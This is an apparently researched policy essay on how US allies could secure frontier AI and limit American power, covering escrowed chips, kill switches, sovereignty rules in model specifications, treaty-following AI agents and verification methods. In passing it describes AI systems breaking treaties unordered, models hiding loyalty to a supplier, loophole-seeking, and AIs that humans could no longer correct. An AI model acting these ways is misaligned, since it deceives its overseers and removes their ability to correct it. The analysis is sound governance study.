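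Brookings expects Washington might respond to a joint project with conditions on chip licences or pressure through security ties. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI. The draft calls membership of Pax Silica incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its immediate target appears to be a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent project by Europe and Japan. According to Reiners, the EU and Canada are looking to work together on alternatives to American AI.

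An ally with its own AI would still have it if the United States stopped needing that ally and a bargain based on that need collapsed. But the ally's AI would be less useful if the leading models improved faster, because the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in ability. The ally's tax offices and hospitals could still function, but its companies and armed forces might be badly outclassed.

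### Finding another supplier

China is the only other source of AI close to the frontier. Its open-weight models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are much cheaper to run than American ones, and Reiners thinks Europeans may find them irresistible. If an ally downloads one and runs it on its own computers, nobody in China can switch that copy off. The ally still has to trust that the model has no hidden flaws, and it relies on Chinese companies to publish the next version. Leicht pointed out in 2025 that even China might publish fewer models if they became too useful to attackers.

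A country can also spread its risk without choosing a side. Chatham House gives the example of Japan, which uses Nvidia chips, American cloud services and American frontier models while it invests in Japanese-language models for government. This takes skilled staff and constant attention, because incompatible data formats and training can gradually make a government dependent on one supplier. Buying from American, Chinese and European companies at once may also make all three sides suspicious, especially in defence.

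Allies can benefit from a rival supplier without threatening to use it. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia chips to China because it thought refusing to sell would only give the market to the Chinese company Huawei. American officials evidently understand that buyers who cannot rely on American technology will look elsewhere. This gives some protection to an ally whose public services can switch between models.

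Forethought goes much further, suggesting that allies could threaten to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment in return for Chinese AI. It reasons that the United States can ignore complaints from allies that have no other source of AI, so they need an alternative that Washington believes they would use.

#### Why the threat could damage the alliance

A threat is convincing only if the ally would rather carry it out than accept exclusion. Japan and South Korea host American troops for protection against China and North Korea, so helping China get better AI would make them less safe. The Netherlands is further away but also relies on the United States for defence. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington could punish a Dutch company for selling that equipment to China.

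To make the threat believable, the ally would have to prepare, for example by building closer relations with Beijing and perhaps drafting contracts. American officials would probably notice this before the ally had threatened anything, and might conclude that it was already changing sides. The ally's attempt to gain bargaining power would then make the United States more likely to abandon it, as Snyder's account predicts.

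Threatening to supply China would also undermine mutual dependence. In Leicht's account, a country gets sensitive AI by being both indispensable and trustworthy. The threat would make an ally look more dangerous to exclude, but much less safe to trust with model weights. It would also give more grounds for the official fear behind the June cut-off, that the models might reach Chinese military intelligence.

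Brookings therefore argues that allies should not use their place in the chip supply chain to exert pressure, and that mutual dependence is already a reason for restraint. It disagrees substantially with Forethought, but less with Winter-Levy, who recommends that countries acquire such positions. The Dutch government can keep ASML strong and in the Netherlands without threatening to withhold its machines, and American officials will still know what they could lose in a dispute.

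The option of turning to Chinese AI would give allies leverage only while the contest between the United States and China remained undecided. If the United States gained a decisive advantage, Chinese AI would no longer be an adequate substitute for American AI, and Washington could stop sales of chip equipment, by force if necessary. If China stayed close behind, allies would keep a second supplier for longer. But the closer China came to overtaking the United States, the more American officials would see an ally's dealings with China as a threat to American security.

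## How a leading ally could limit its own power

Bargains over chips and access protect a weaker ally only while the leading ally needs something from it. To stay safe after that, the weaker ally would need the leading ally to have already placed limits on itself that it could not easily remove. Patell and Guest describe in detail how the United States could do this. They wrote about adversaries, but many of their measures could also reassure allies. Some would cause the United States serious losses if it broke a promise of restraint, and others would make it unable to break one.

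### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is a promise or action that exposes a government to some loss. The loss can reveal what the government intends, or change what it will later find worth doing. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the government incurs the loss and whether the loss depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
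|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that voters and other states would hold it to |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party |

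Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint because an aggressive government would pay them too. Suppose an adversary will start a preventive war unless the United States pays for a signal, and the war would cost the United States 10. Dominating the adversary later would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 60 to avoid the war and gain the chance to dominate. The adversary therefore learns nothing from seeing the United States pay. Spreading the payments over later years makes no difference, since the government owes them whether or not it attacks.

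Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because only a government that breaks its promise loses anything. In the example, a penalty of 50 would be enough to make even the aggressive government hold back. Although the adversary still would not know which kind of government it faced, it could expect either kind to hold back. It would be hard to find a penalty that large, especially one that would still matter after AI had made the United States far richer and stronger.

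The numbers are smaller between allies. A worried ally would hedge instead of going to war, so the United States might lose 2 instead of 10, and dominating a friend might be worth only 3. A penalty of 3 would be enough to deter domination, and lost goodwill and trouble with voters might come close to that. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment on East Asia in which the researcher Takei concluded that the prospect of damage to a state's reputation can make its assurances credible. But a restrained American government would give up at most 2 to prevent the hedging. Allies should therefore expect few gestures that require a large sacrifice, and ask mainly for limits that do the United States little harm unless it breaks them.

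Regular diplomatic contact is more useful than private assurances, because it can reveal changes in a government's aims. The United States could also appoint officials with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Allies are better placed than adversaries to judge such appointments, because their own officials have often worked with the same people for years.

### Taking the option away

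Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it extremely difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival later. If other governments were sure the United States had taken such a step, they would be completely reassured, whoever won the next American election. The guarantee could limit the abilities of American AI systems, for example by ensuring that none could design a revolutionary weapon. Alternatively, it could ensure that any system able to design one would refuse to do so, even on its operator's orders.

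There are four main obstacles:

- Steering AI: developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5. It is also hard to leave out a dangerous ability, because such abilities may emerge as a system becomes more capable in general.
- Proving it: other countries would have to be confident that the systems they know about have the limit, and that there are no secret systems without it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so a single inspection would not be enough.
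- Dual-use inventions: an AI that would never help with an attack could still invent a material or an engine that people then used in one. Preventing this would mean giving up a great deal of useful research.
- Successor systems: AI already helps to build the next generation of AI. A limit lasts only if each system refuses to help build a successor without it. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the limit on, the chance that it survived ten generations would be about 60%.

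Making an AI's limits permanent would create new dangers. Developers may need to change an AI's goals if they discover a fault, and a permanent limit would make that harder. A technique that could make AI respect sovereignty forever could also make it follow much worse principles forever. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. This may be enough for allies, who mostly start with less to fear from each other than adversaries do.

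### Sovereignty in a model specification

A model specification is a document in which a developer states how it intends its AI to behave; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The developer then trains the model to follow the specification, though the training sometimes fails. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. A model trained this way should refuse to plan an invasion of Denmark or a secret campaign to bring down its government.

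Such a rule would be useful even if officials could get around it. The American government could commit to a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removed a guarantee, and strict limits on who could use the unrestricted version. Officials who wanted to coerce an ally would then have to break published rules. Retraining the model would also take time and involve people who might object. These obstacles would restore part of a protection that allies may lose as AI takes over work that now requires the consent of many officers and officials.

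Forethought advises middle powers to start demanding transparency about the specifications of powerful models that the American government uses. A published specification for the commercial version would not be enough if the armed forces used a version with a different specification. The government may resist, given its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The rule would also be hard to word. Invasion is easy to define, but Trump's tariff threat over Greenland used an ordinary tool of trade policy. A model would be useless to trade officials if it refused to help with any tariff meant to influence another government, but if it helped with all of them, it would have helped with the Greenland threat. Allies would probably do better with a narrow rule, such as a ban on helping to pressure another state to give up territory.

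### AI that follows treaties

Another possibility is to use the text of a treaty as the rule. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, that obey their government except where this would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would go through roughly these steps:

1. Look for anything in its goal or plan that might break the treaty.
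2. Find the relevant provisions and work out the plausible ways to read them.
3. If the text is unclear, consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty.
4. Estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and compare this with the level of risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. Go ahead if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise refuse.

The tribunal would consist of people, and it could rule on hypothetical cases. Allies could then discover that they disagreed about a provision before they had to rely on it in a crisis.

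Maas and Olasunkanmi are thinking partly of unequal agreements, such as a leading country's promise to share the benefits of AI with countries that are behind. They think treaty-following AI agents might make such a promise almost irrevocable. This is more plausible for a ban than for a duty to deliver something. If an agent refuses to attack, the attack may not happen, but a government could end deliveries to an ally by switching off the agent that makes them.

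Without some such limit, AI could make treaties less reliable. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, argues that AI agents willing to break the law make it harder for states to credibly promise what they will do once they have advanced AI. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, while an obedient AI would probably do neither. An AI might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. The injured ally could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume that someone had.

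AI is already fairly good at legal argument. In an experiment at the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented case before an international court, judges gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores. A few scores were nearly perfect, though the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation and clarity. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law but then used a different method to reach their answers.

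Models have improved since these experiments, but better legal skills would not remove the main danger. An AI with those skills would also be better at finding loopholes, and one trained to please its users may prefer whichever reading suits its government. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap here, since the proposal assumes that an AI can reflect on whether an action is legal and then decide to refuse. A government could also divide a forbidden operation among several agents, each doing only a lawful part, or give the work to a private company's agents. The treaty would have to cover all of these cases.

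Existing defence treaties would give an agent little to go on, because they hardly cover how members treat one another.

### A larger role for Congress

Patell and Guest also suggest that the president should have to consult Congress before a first strike with any kind of weapon. By a first strike, they mean an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Presidents have read this narrowly. Barack Obama's administration argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply.

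A new law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An autonomous drone attack that lasted an afternoon might meet neither condition.

Secret operations are a larger gap in oversight. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees of a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit that notice to eight members of Congress, and can extend the limit after 180 days. Congress could abolish the extension or set a firm deadline for telling the full committees. It could also end the waivers that let the Pentagon disclose its most secret weapons programmes to only a few members.

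These measures require no new technology, and they suit allies better than adversaries because allies have many more friends in Congress and among American voters. But Congress does not always side with allies, and in 1946 it shut Britain out of nuclear cooperation. War powers also do not cover tariffs or export controls, which allies have more reason to expect than a first strike. A law requiring notice and a public explanation before the government cut allied states off from AI would have been more relevant in June 2026. Congress could repeal any of these laws, but it would have to do so openly, which would at least warn allies.

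### Chips held on allied soil

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable for its owner, who loses it by breaking a promise. Patell and Guest think AI chips would make a good deposit. The United States could keep many of them in a country it had little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise of restraint, the host could seize or destroy them. If the deposit were money, the United States would want a repayment date, and an aggressive U.S. government could wait until then to attack. Chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them.

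The main problem is how much to deposit. Suppose the United States kept $200 billion worth of chips in Japan. That is about 0.7% of its current $30 trillion economy, so losing them would hurt. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same deposit would be only 0.07% of it. Keeping the original proportion would take a deposit of about $2 trillion. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing something that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

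A country with a decisive advantage might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it saw the United States attack another country, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once. In a dispute between allies, the United States is much more likely to threaten to withdraw its troops than to raid a data centre in Osaka, and Japan might give the chips back to keep the troops.

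To control an American-owned data centre on its soil, an ally would need physical custody of the chips and its own staff to run them. Lawfare points out that no guarantee can put American-owned cloud or AI services beyond the reach of the American government. If the United States cut off those services, the ally could seize the chips and run open-weight models on them, whereas destroying the chips would punish the United States without helping the ally.

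Escrow suits allies far better than adversaries. The United States is very unlikely to deposit its best chips in China after years of trying to keep them out, but American companies already want to build data centres in allied countries. The deposit would be small at first. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expect even the planned gigawatt-scale sites in Australia and France to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier.

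### Kill switches in allied hands

The American government can already disable the AI and cloud services that allies buy from American companies, by cutting off access or updates. Forethought suggests that allies might eventually demand a similar power over the United States. Allies would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep giving them access to its best AI. If the United States withdrew that access, allies could destroy its data centres. This arrangement is meant for a late stage, when governments fully understand what superintelligence could do and allies fear that the United States will soon no longer need them.

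A kill switch could disable AI chips without destroying them. In 2024 CNAS proposed a chip that works only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Versions of the technology exist, though CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. If allies issued the licences for chips in American data centres, they could let the licences expire during a dispute and renew them afterwards. Washington might find this threat easier to believe than a threat to destroy its data centres, because Japan or Germany could carry it out without permanently damaging a country that protects it.

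The most developed plan of this kind, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is for rivals. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived in the scenario. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's kill switches, which each country would hold over the other's new computing power. If the deal collapsed, the switches would destroy the computing power that each side had added since the deal began. Allies could also limit kill switches to new chips, since the United States would be more likely to accept a switch on chips it had yet to receive than on those it already owned.

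Any kill switch could be misused. Suppose five allies each held one, and each had a 2% chance a year of misusing it. If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one misuse in a given year would be almost 10%. If three of the five had to act together, the chance would fall below 0.01%. However, Washington could then make the switch useless by winning over any three allies, perhaps by offering them better access.

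Patell and Guest consider an automatic version, which would lock or destroy important American assets if it detected an American first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned after a party reported a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic mechanism would not depend on an ally's courage, but an enemy might trigger it with false evidence. If China shut down American data centres this way during a war over Taiwan, Japan would suffer almost as much as the United States.

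### Weapons that can only defend

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack. An active shield might fire only after detecting an attack on its owner. Nuclear weapons already have a loosely similar device, an electronic lock that prevents unauthorised firing. The lock restrains individuals but not the government that owns the weapon.

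Active shields would reassure other countries only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and nobody could secretly remove the limits. They would also have to be very hard to deceive. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A limit based on location is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

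Limiting where a weapon can operate suits adversaries better than allies. If a missile could not operate over Poland, it could not be used to attack Poland or to help defend it. The Polish government might hold a key that unlocked the weapon, as Britain did with American Thor missiles, but Poland would then depend on that key working in the first minutes of a war. The limit would also do little about the pressure that allies have most reason to fear from the United States, which rarely involves weapons.

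### An AI that refuses to crush middle powers

The first stage of Forethought's plan is to keep middle powers economically and militarily strong while AI improves. The second stage is a fallback in which middle powers would use whatever influence they had left to ensure that American superintelligence would never attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gave the order. The United States could still outgrow them, but their citizens could be free and very rich. A more ambitious version would also make the AI guarantee their continued access to frontier models.

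In the optimistic case, limiting its own power would be a small sacrifice for the United States. It could still protect itself and become as rich as it liked, and would lose only an option it hardly wants. In return, other countries would trade with it and leave its data centres alone.

Forethought also raises the strongest objection to its own plan, which is that an AI's refusal binds the United States only if the United States cannot remove it. The American government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law, or send the army to destroy the computers. It would therefore have to hand over military and political power to the AI permanently, which many Americans would consider insane. Allies could not confirm that the limit was binding just by inspecting the AI's training. They would have to judge whether people and other AI systems together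 could overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

Handing control to an AI would be dangerous for allies too. If the AI turned out to have a serious fault, nobody in Washington could correct it, and Britain or Japan would be no safer than the United States. Forethought expects that governments would hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which they could not take it back. Allies might therefore not know when they had become safe or when everyone had lost control.

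A time limit would make the commitment less drastic. For example, an AI that refused for two years to help crush middle powers might protect them through a short burst of software progress. After that, further growth would depend more on chips and factories, so allies in the supply chain would regain some influence. But two years of protection would do little to reassure middle powers if the United States kept its advantage afterwards.

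An AI's refusal that the United States could remove only with effort would be weaker, but much safer, than one it could not remove at all. If retraining the AI took three months and allies could detect the attempt, they could use that time to object, withhold supplies or appeal to Congress. That might be enough to stop a hasty government, but not a patient one that already had a decisive advantage.

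### Why Washington might agree

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war. It has less to fear from its allies than it had from the Soviet Union, but restraint toward them would also require it to give up less. A promise not to coerce the Netherlands, for example, would be a small concession if it helped to secure a steady supply of ASML's machines.

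American leaders might also want to restrain their successors. A president who expects to use AI responsibly may not trust the next one to do so, and many of the rules that protect allies would also protect Americans. An AI that refused to help overthrow a foreign government could also refuse to help subvert its own country's elections. The United States cannot be certain of staying ahead, so it might accept limits that would also apply to any country that overtook it. Patell and Guest think a joint agreement might allow stronger measures than one country could take alone, but they leave the details to future research.

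Current American policy does not favour such limits. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was criticising Europe for lacking a robust AI industry, while models, chips and infrastructure were becoming new instruments of American influence. A government that values its power to withdraw access is unlikely to give allies a way to punish it for doing so. Members of Congress objected in 1947 to Britain's veto over the atomic bomb, and an allied kill switch on American data centres would be a much greater intrusion. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today, and they are not sure it should. They also worry that once a country can bind itself, others may pressure it into commitments that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty.

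Allies could much more realistically ask the United States to publish specifications for its government AI and accept a legal duty to explain any cut-off, because both measures would leave it in control of its own systems. Allies have good reason to ask soon, before their bargaining position weakens.

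## How allies could check each other's AI work

A published specification for the American government's AI would reassure allies only if they could find out whether the government was really using a model that followed it. Verification means ways for one party to an agreement to find out whether another is keeping it. A worried ally would have five main questions:

- How much compute does the other country have, and where is it?
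- What is the country training?
- What will the finished model do, and what will it refuse to do?
- Who is giving the model instructions?
- Is there a project that the country has not declared?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. A full version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and a cheating country would have to evade every layer in use. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it about 6% of the time.

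Baker and colleagues had rivals such as the United States and China in mind. Most of the methods would work the same way between allies, but allies would find some easier to accept and others surprisingly awkward.

### Counting the chips

The simplest method is a register in which owners record their AI chips, where they keep them, and every sale. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Older chips are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered only 15% of the chips.

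Export records help fill in a register, but smuggled chips don't appear in them. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests comparing buyers' stated plans for their chips with their usual business, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. These checks would help enforce export controls now and give practice for later agreements on AI.

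Inspectors can test a register by looking for a random sample of the chips listed in it. Suppose 1,000 chips were missing from a data centre with 100,000 declared chips. Inspectors who looked for a random 300 of them would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. If the same 1,000 were missing from a national register of ten million, inspectors would have to look for about 30,000 chips for the same chance.

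A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 100 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key to another machine. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's tracking tool already covers 100,000 chips and is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Osaka from Shanghai, but not to identify a building.

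### Checking what the chips are training

An ally could learn from a register that a large data centre existed, but not what it was used for. One way to find out is to repeat small parts of the work. The developer keeps a record of its training run, including the code, the data, and copies of the model weights saved at regular points. Inspectors choose a few stretches between saved copies at random, rerun them, and check whether they get nearly the same weights.

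An ally determined to cheat could invent a record that passed this test, so inspectors would need further checks for fakes. It could also disguise one large training run as several small ones by starting each from the weights the previous one produced. To prevent this, an agreement could require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce.

If an ally checks a developer's AI work by re-running it, the developer has to hand over its most valuable secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a way to avoid this using a neutral data centre that both sides supervise. During training, the developer's chips produce a short code from the data and weights, called a cryptographic commitment. The code reveals nothing about them, but any later change to them would produce a different code. The developer later brings the original files to the neutral site, where a program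 that both sides have read confirms that they match the code, tests them and reports only whether they follow the rules. Both sides can check the program line by line for leaks, which they couldn't do with a human inspector's memory.

Network monitoring uses devices on the cables to record a random sample of the data that servers exchange. Inspectors then compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Such monitoring would help only with data centres that inspectors already know about.

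Power meters and similar sensors can support "compute accounting", in which inspectors estimate the total computation the chips performed and subtract everything the owner has declared. Any large remainder needs explaining, although the explanation may be innocent. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

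Some of these methods are now in trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from about the end of July by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system for re-running work, with network monitors on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. These are small experiments, and David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to use. Governments that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

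### Testing what a model will do

Government institutes already test models from companies in other countries, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos Preview. But to run such a test, either the institute has to send its questions to the company, which could then train the model to pass, or the company has to give the institute its model weights.

In August 2026 Google and several partners showed that neither side has to take this risk. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes their trial with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The test ran inside a protected area of Google's cloud computers, where the institute could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,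 a post by OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software. An earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

This was progress, but Flash-Lite is a small model that was already well behind the frontier. Harack also warns that companies designed this kind of protection for commercial use, and that it might not stop a determined state like the United States or China. It is therefore more suitable for testing a commercial model than one that contains military secrets.

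A test is also useful only if the country then uses the model that was tested. Inspectors could check this by comparing a code computed from the tested weights with one computed from the weights in use. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, asks for ways to confirm that a system is running exactly the approved weights.

#### Hidden loyalties

An ally that relies on a supplied model would also want to know whether the model would secretly favour the supplier in a crisis. Ordinary tests cannot rule this out. They cover a tiny share of the situations a model might face, and a model that behaves perfectly in every test could behave differently in a situation the testers never thought of. Testers who can study the weights, training data and training records are more likely to find a problem, but no known method would let them certify that there is none. A careful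 government would therefore also limit what any one foreign model controls and compare its advice with that of models from other suppliers.

#### Who is giving the instructions

How a government uses its AI is probably the hardest of the five questions for allies to answer. In principle, chips could sign a record of which model produced an output and which instructions it was following. Officials who secretly used a different model, or gave the approved one a forbidden order, would leave evidence. But few governments would show even an ally their orders to military AI, which are among their most closely guarded secrets. A program could search the records for one kind of violation and report only whether it found any, as in a neutral data centre. It would have to recognise a plan to coerce Denmark, for example, among thousands of lawful orders. AI in weapons would be harder still to check,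 and Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect detailed rules on it to face severe political obstacles.

### Would anyone notice 1,000 chips?

A secret project with 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform about 10^24 operations in 30 days (1,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds).

Satellites would probably miss the project, which would use about one megawatt of power. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres only above about ten megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building, while a one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its test sample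 but missed all four below.

Electricity records would be little better. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do cold stores and many factories. The number of known data centres that use at least one megawatt is somewhere between about 1,300 and 30,000.

The project might be easier to hide inside a declared data centre. It would account for 1% of the computing at a site with 100,000 chips, which is too little for power sensors with a margin of error of several percent to detect. Network monitors might detect it if they covered the servers involved, because the data passing between those servers would not match any declared work.

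A chip register would reveal the project if all 1,000 chips were new and inspectors had tracked them from the factory, but not if they came from the millions of chips that nobody has traced to an owner.

The remaining check is that people who know about a secret project might report it. Suppose each of them had an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one report would be 23% with 5 people, 64% with 20, and over 99% with 100. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini model, so frontier projects have had many potential whistleblowers. But a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. An agreement can make reports more likely by protecting and paying people who report violations, and by giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors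 so that an employer can't tell who reported one.

#### How much a small project matters

Whether an ally should worry about missing this project depends on what 10^24 operations can produce. The strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above that size, while two others would set the limit at 10^27. Reaching that limit would take 100,000 of the same chips more than nine months. The chips would draw about 130 megawatts. Hiding a site of that size would be hard, although Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out.

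A bid for a decisive advantage would probably need at least that much computing today, so an ally has a reasonable chance of learning that such a project exists. That chance may shrink as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level every year, a run that needs 10^27 operations now would need only 10^24 in a little over six years.

### How soon the methods could be ready

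The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to design and put in place. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
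| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Locating chips by reply time | High | 2–4 years |
| Protected testing of models | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Secure devices attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
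| Chips that block training operations | Low | 2–15 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No effort on that scale has followed, so most of the wait probably still lies ahead, even though the estimates are two years old. Baker and colleagues could identify only \$4.1 million in 2024 grants for devices attached to chips, with another \$2–10 million expected for related hardware in 2025.

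The research would cost much less than the equipment. Many existing chips may have security flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of them at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would cost about \$600 billion, close to what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. External sensors would avoid the need to replace chips, but checking each chip closely would take millions of sensors. Using one sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

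### Hardware that enforces the rules

Most of these methods report a violation and leave governments to respond. Some hardware could prevent the violation in the first place.

One design adds a condition to the chip licences that CNAS proposed. Each chip keeps a record of its work, and the inspecting side renews the chip's licence only if the record shows that this work followed the rules. A chip in a secret data centre would soon become useless, because nobody could submit its records without revealing the data centre.

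Another design limits the connections between chips. A data centre could arrange its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers written questions, because only text has to leave the group. Training a large model across thousands of chips would be very slow, because the groups would constantly have to exchange large updates to the weights. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras to watch them. The design needs little new technology. However, it would hamper models that produce images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could eventually defeat it.

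Owners would try to get around such limits, so the hardware must resist tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed case that holds the AI chip and a small security processor, and disables the chip if someone opens the case. The security processor can be simpler than the AI chip, so it is easier to secure. But such devices have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and a competitor's protective technologies in 2024 alone.

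Like allied kill switches, such devices could be misused, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a weaker version that would suit allies better, in which the country that owns the chips issues its own licences and the other side can only watch. The United States would keep control of its data centres, but its allies would learn of any large group of undeclared chips.

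### What changes between allies

Allies start with more trust than rivals do, so they may accept a method that catches most violations instead of nearly all of them.

#### Shared intelligence and spying

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange intelligence with the United States more fully than other allies do, which would help all five watch a country outside the group. Baker and colleagues point out that a state with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to detect Chinese cheating, since Washington would have strong reasons to look for it. But allies can't rely on American intelligence to tell them about a secret American project.

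An ally could instead spy on another's AI work, as allies already spy on each other. In 2013 German media reported that the US National Security Agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel said spying between friends was unacceptable. A year later the German press reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had recorded calls by two American secretaries of state. German officials said the recordings were accidental.

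Spying needs no permission, which makes it attractive to an ally when the United States refuses to give it access, but it is a poor way to build confidence. The ally may be unable to reveal a violation without exposing its source, and if it finds none, it cannot easily use that to reassure others. American investigators who caught an allied agent inside an AI company would also find it hard to tell whether the agent wanted to check the company's work or steal its model weights. Either way, the ally could lose access to American AI.

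#### Security clearances

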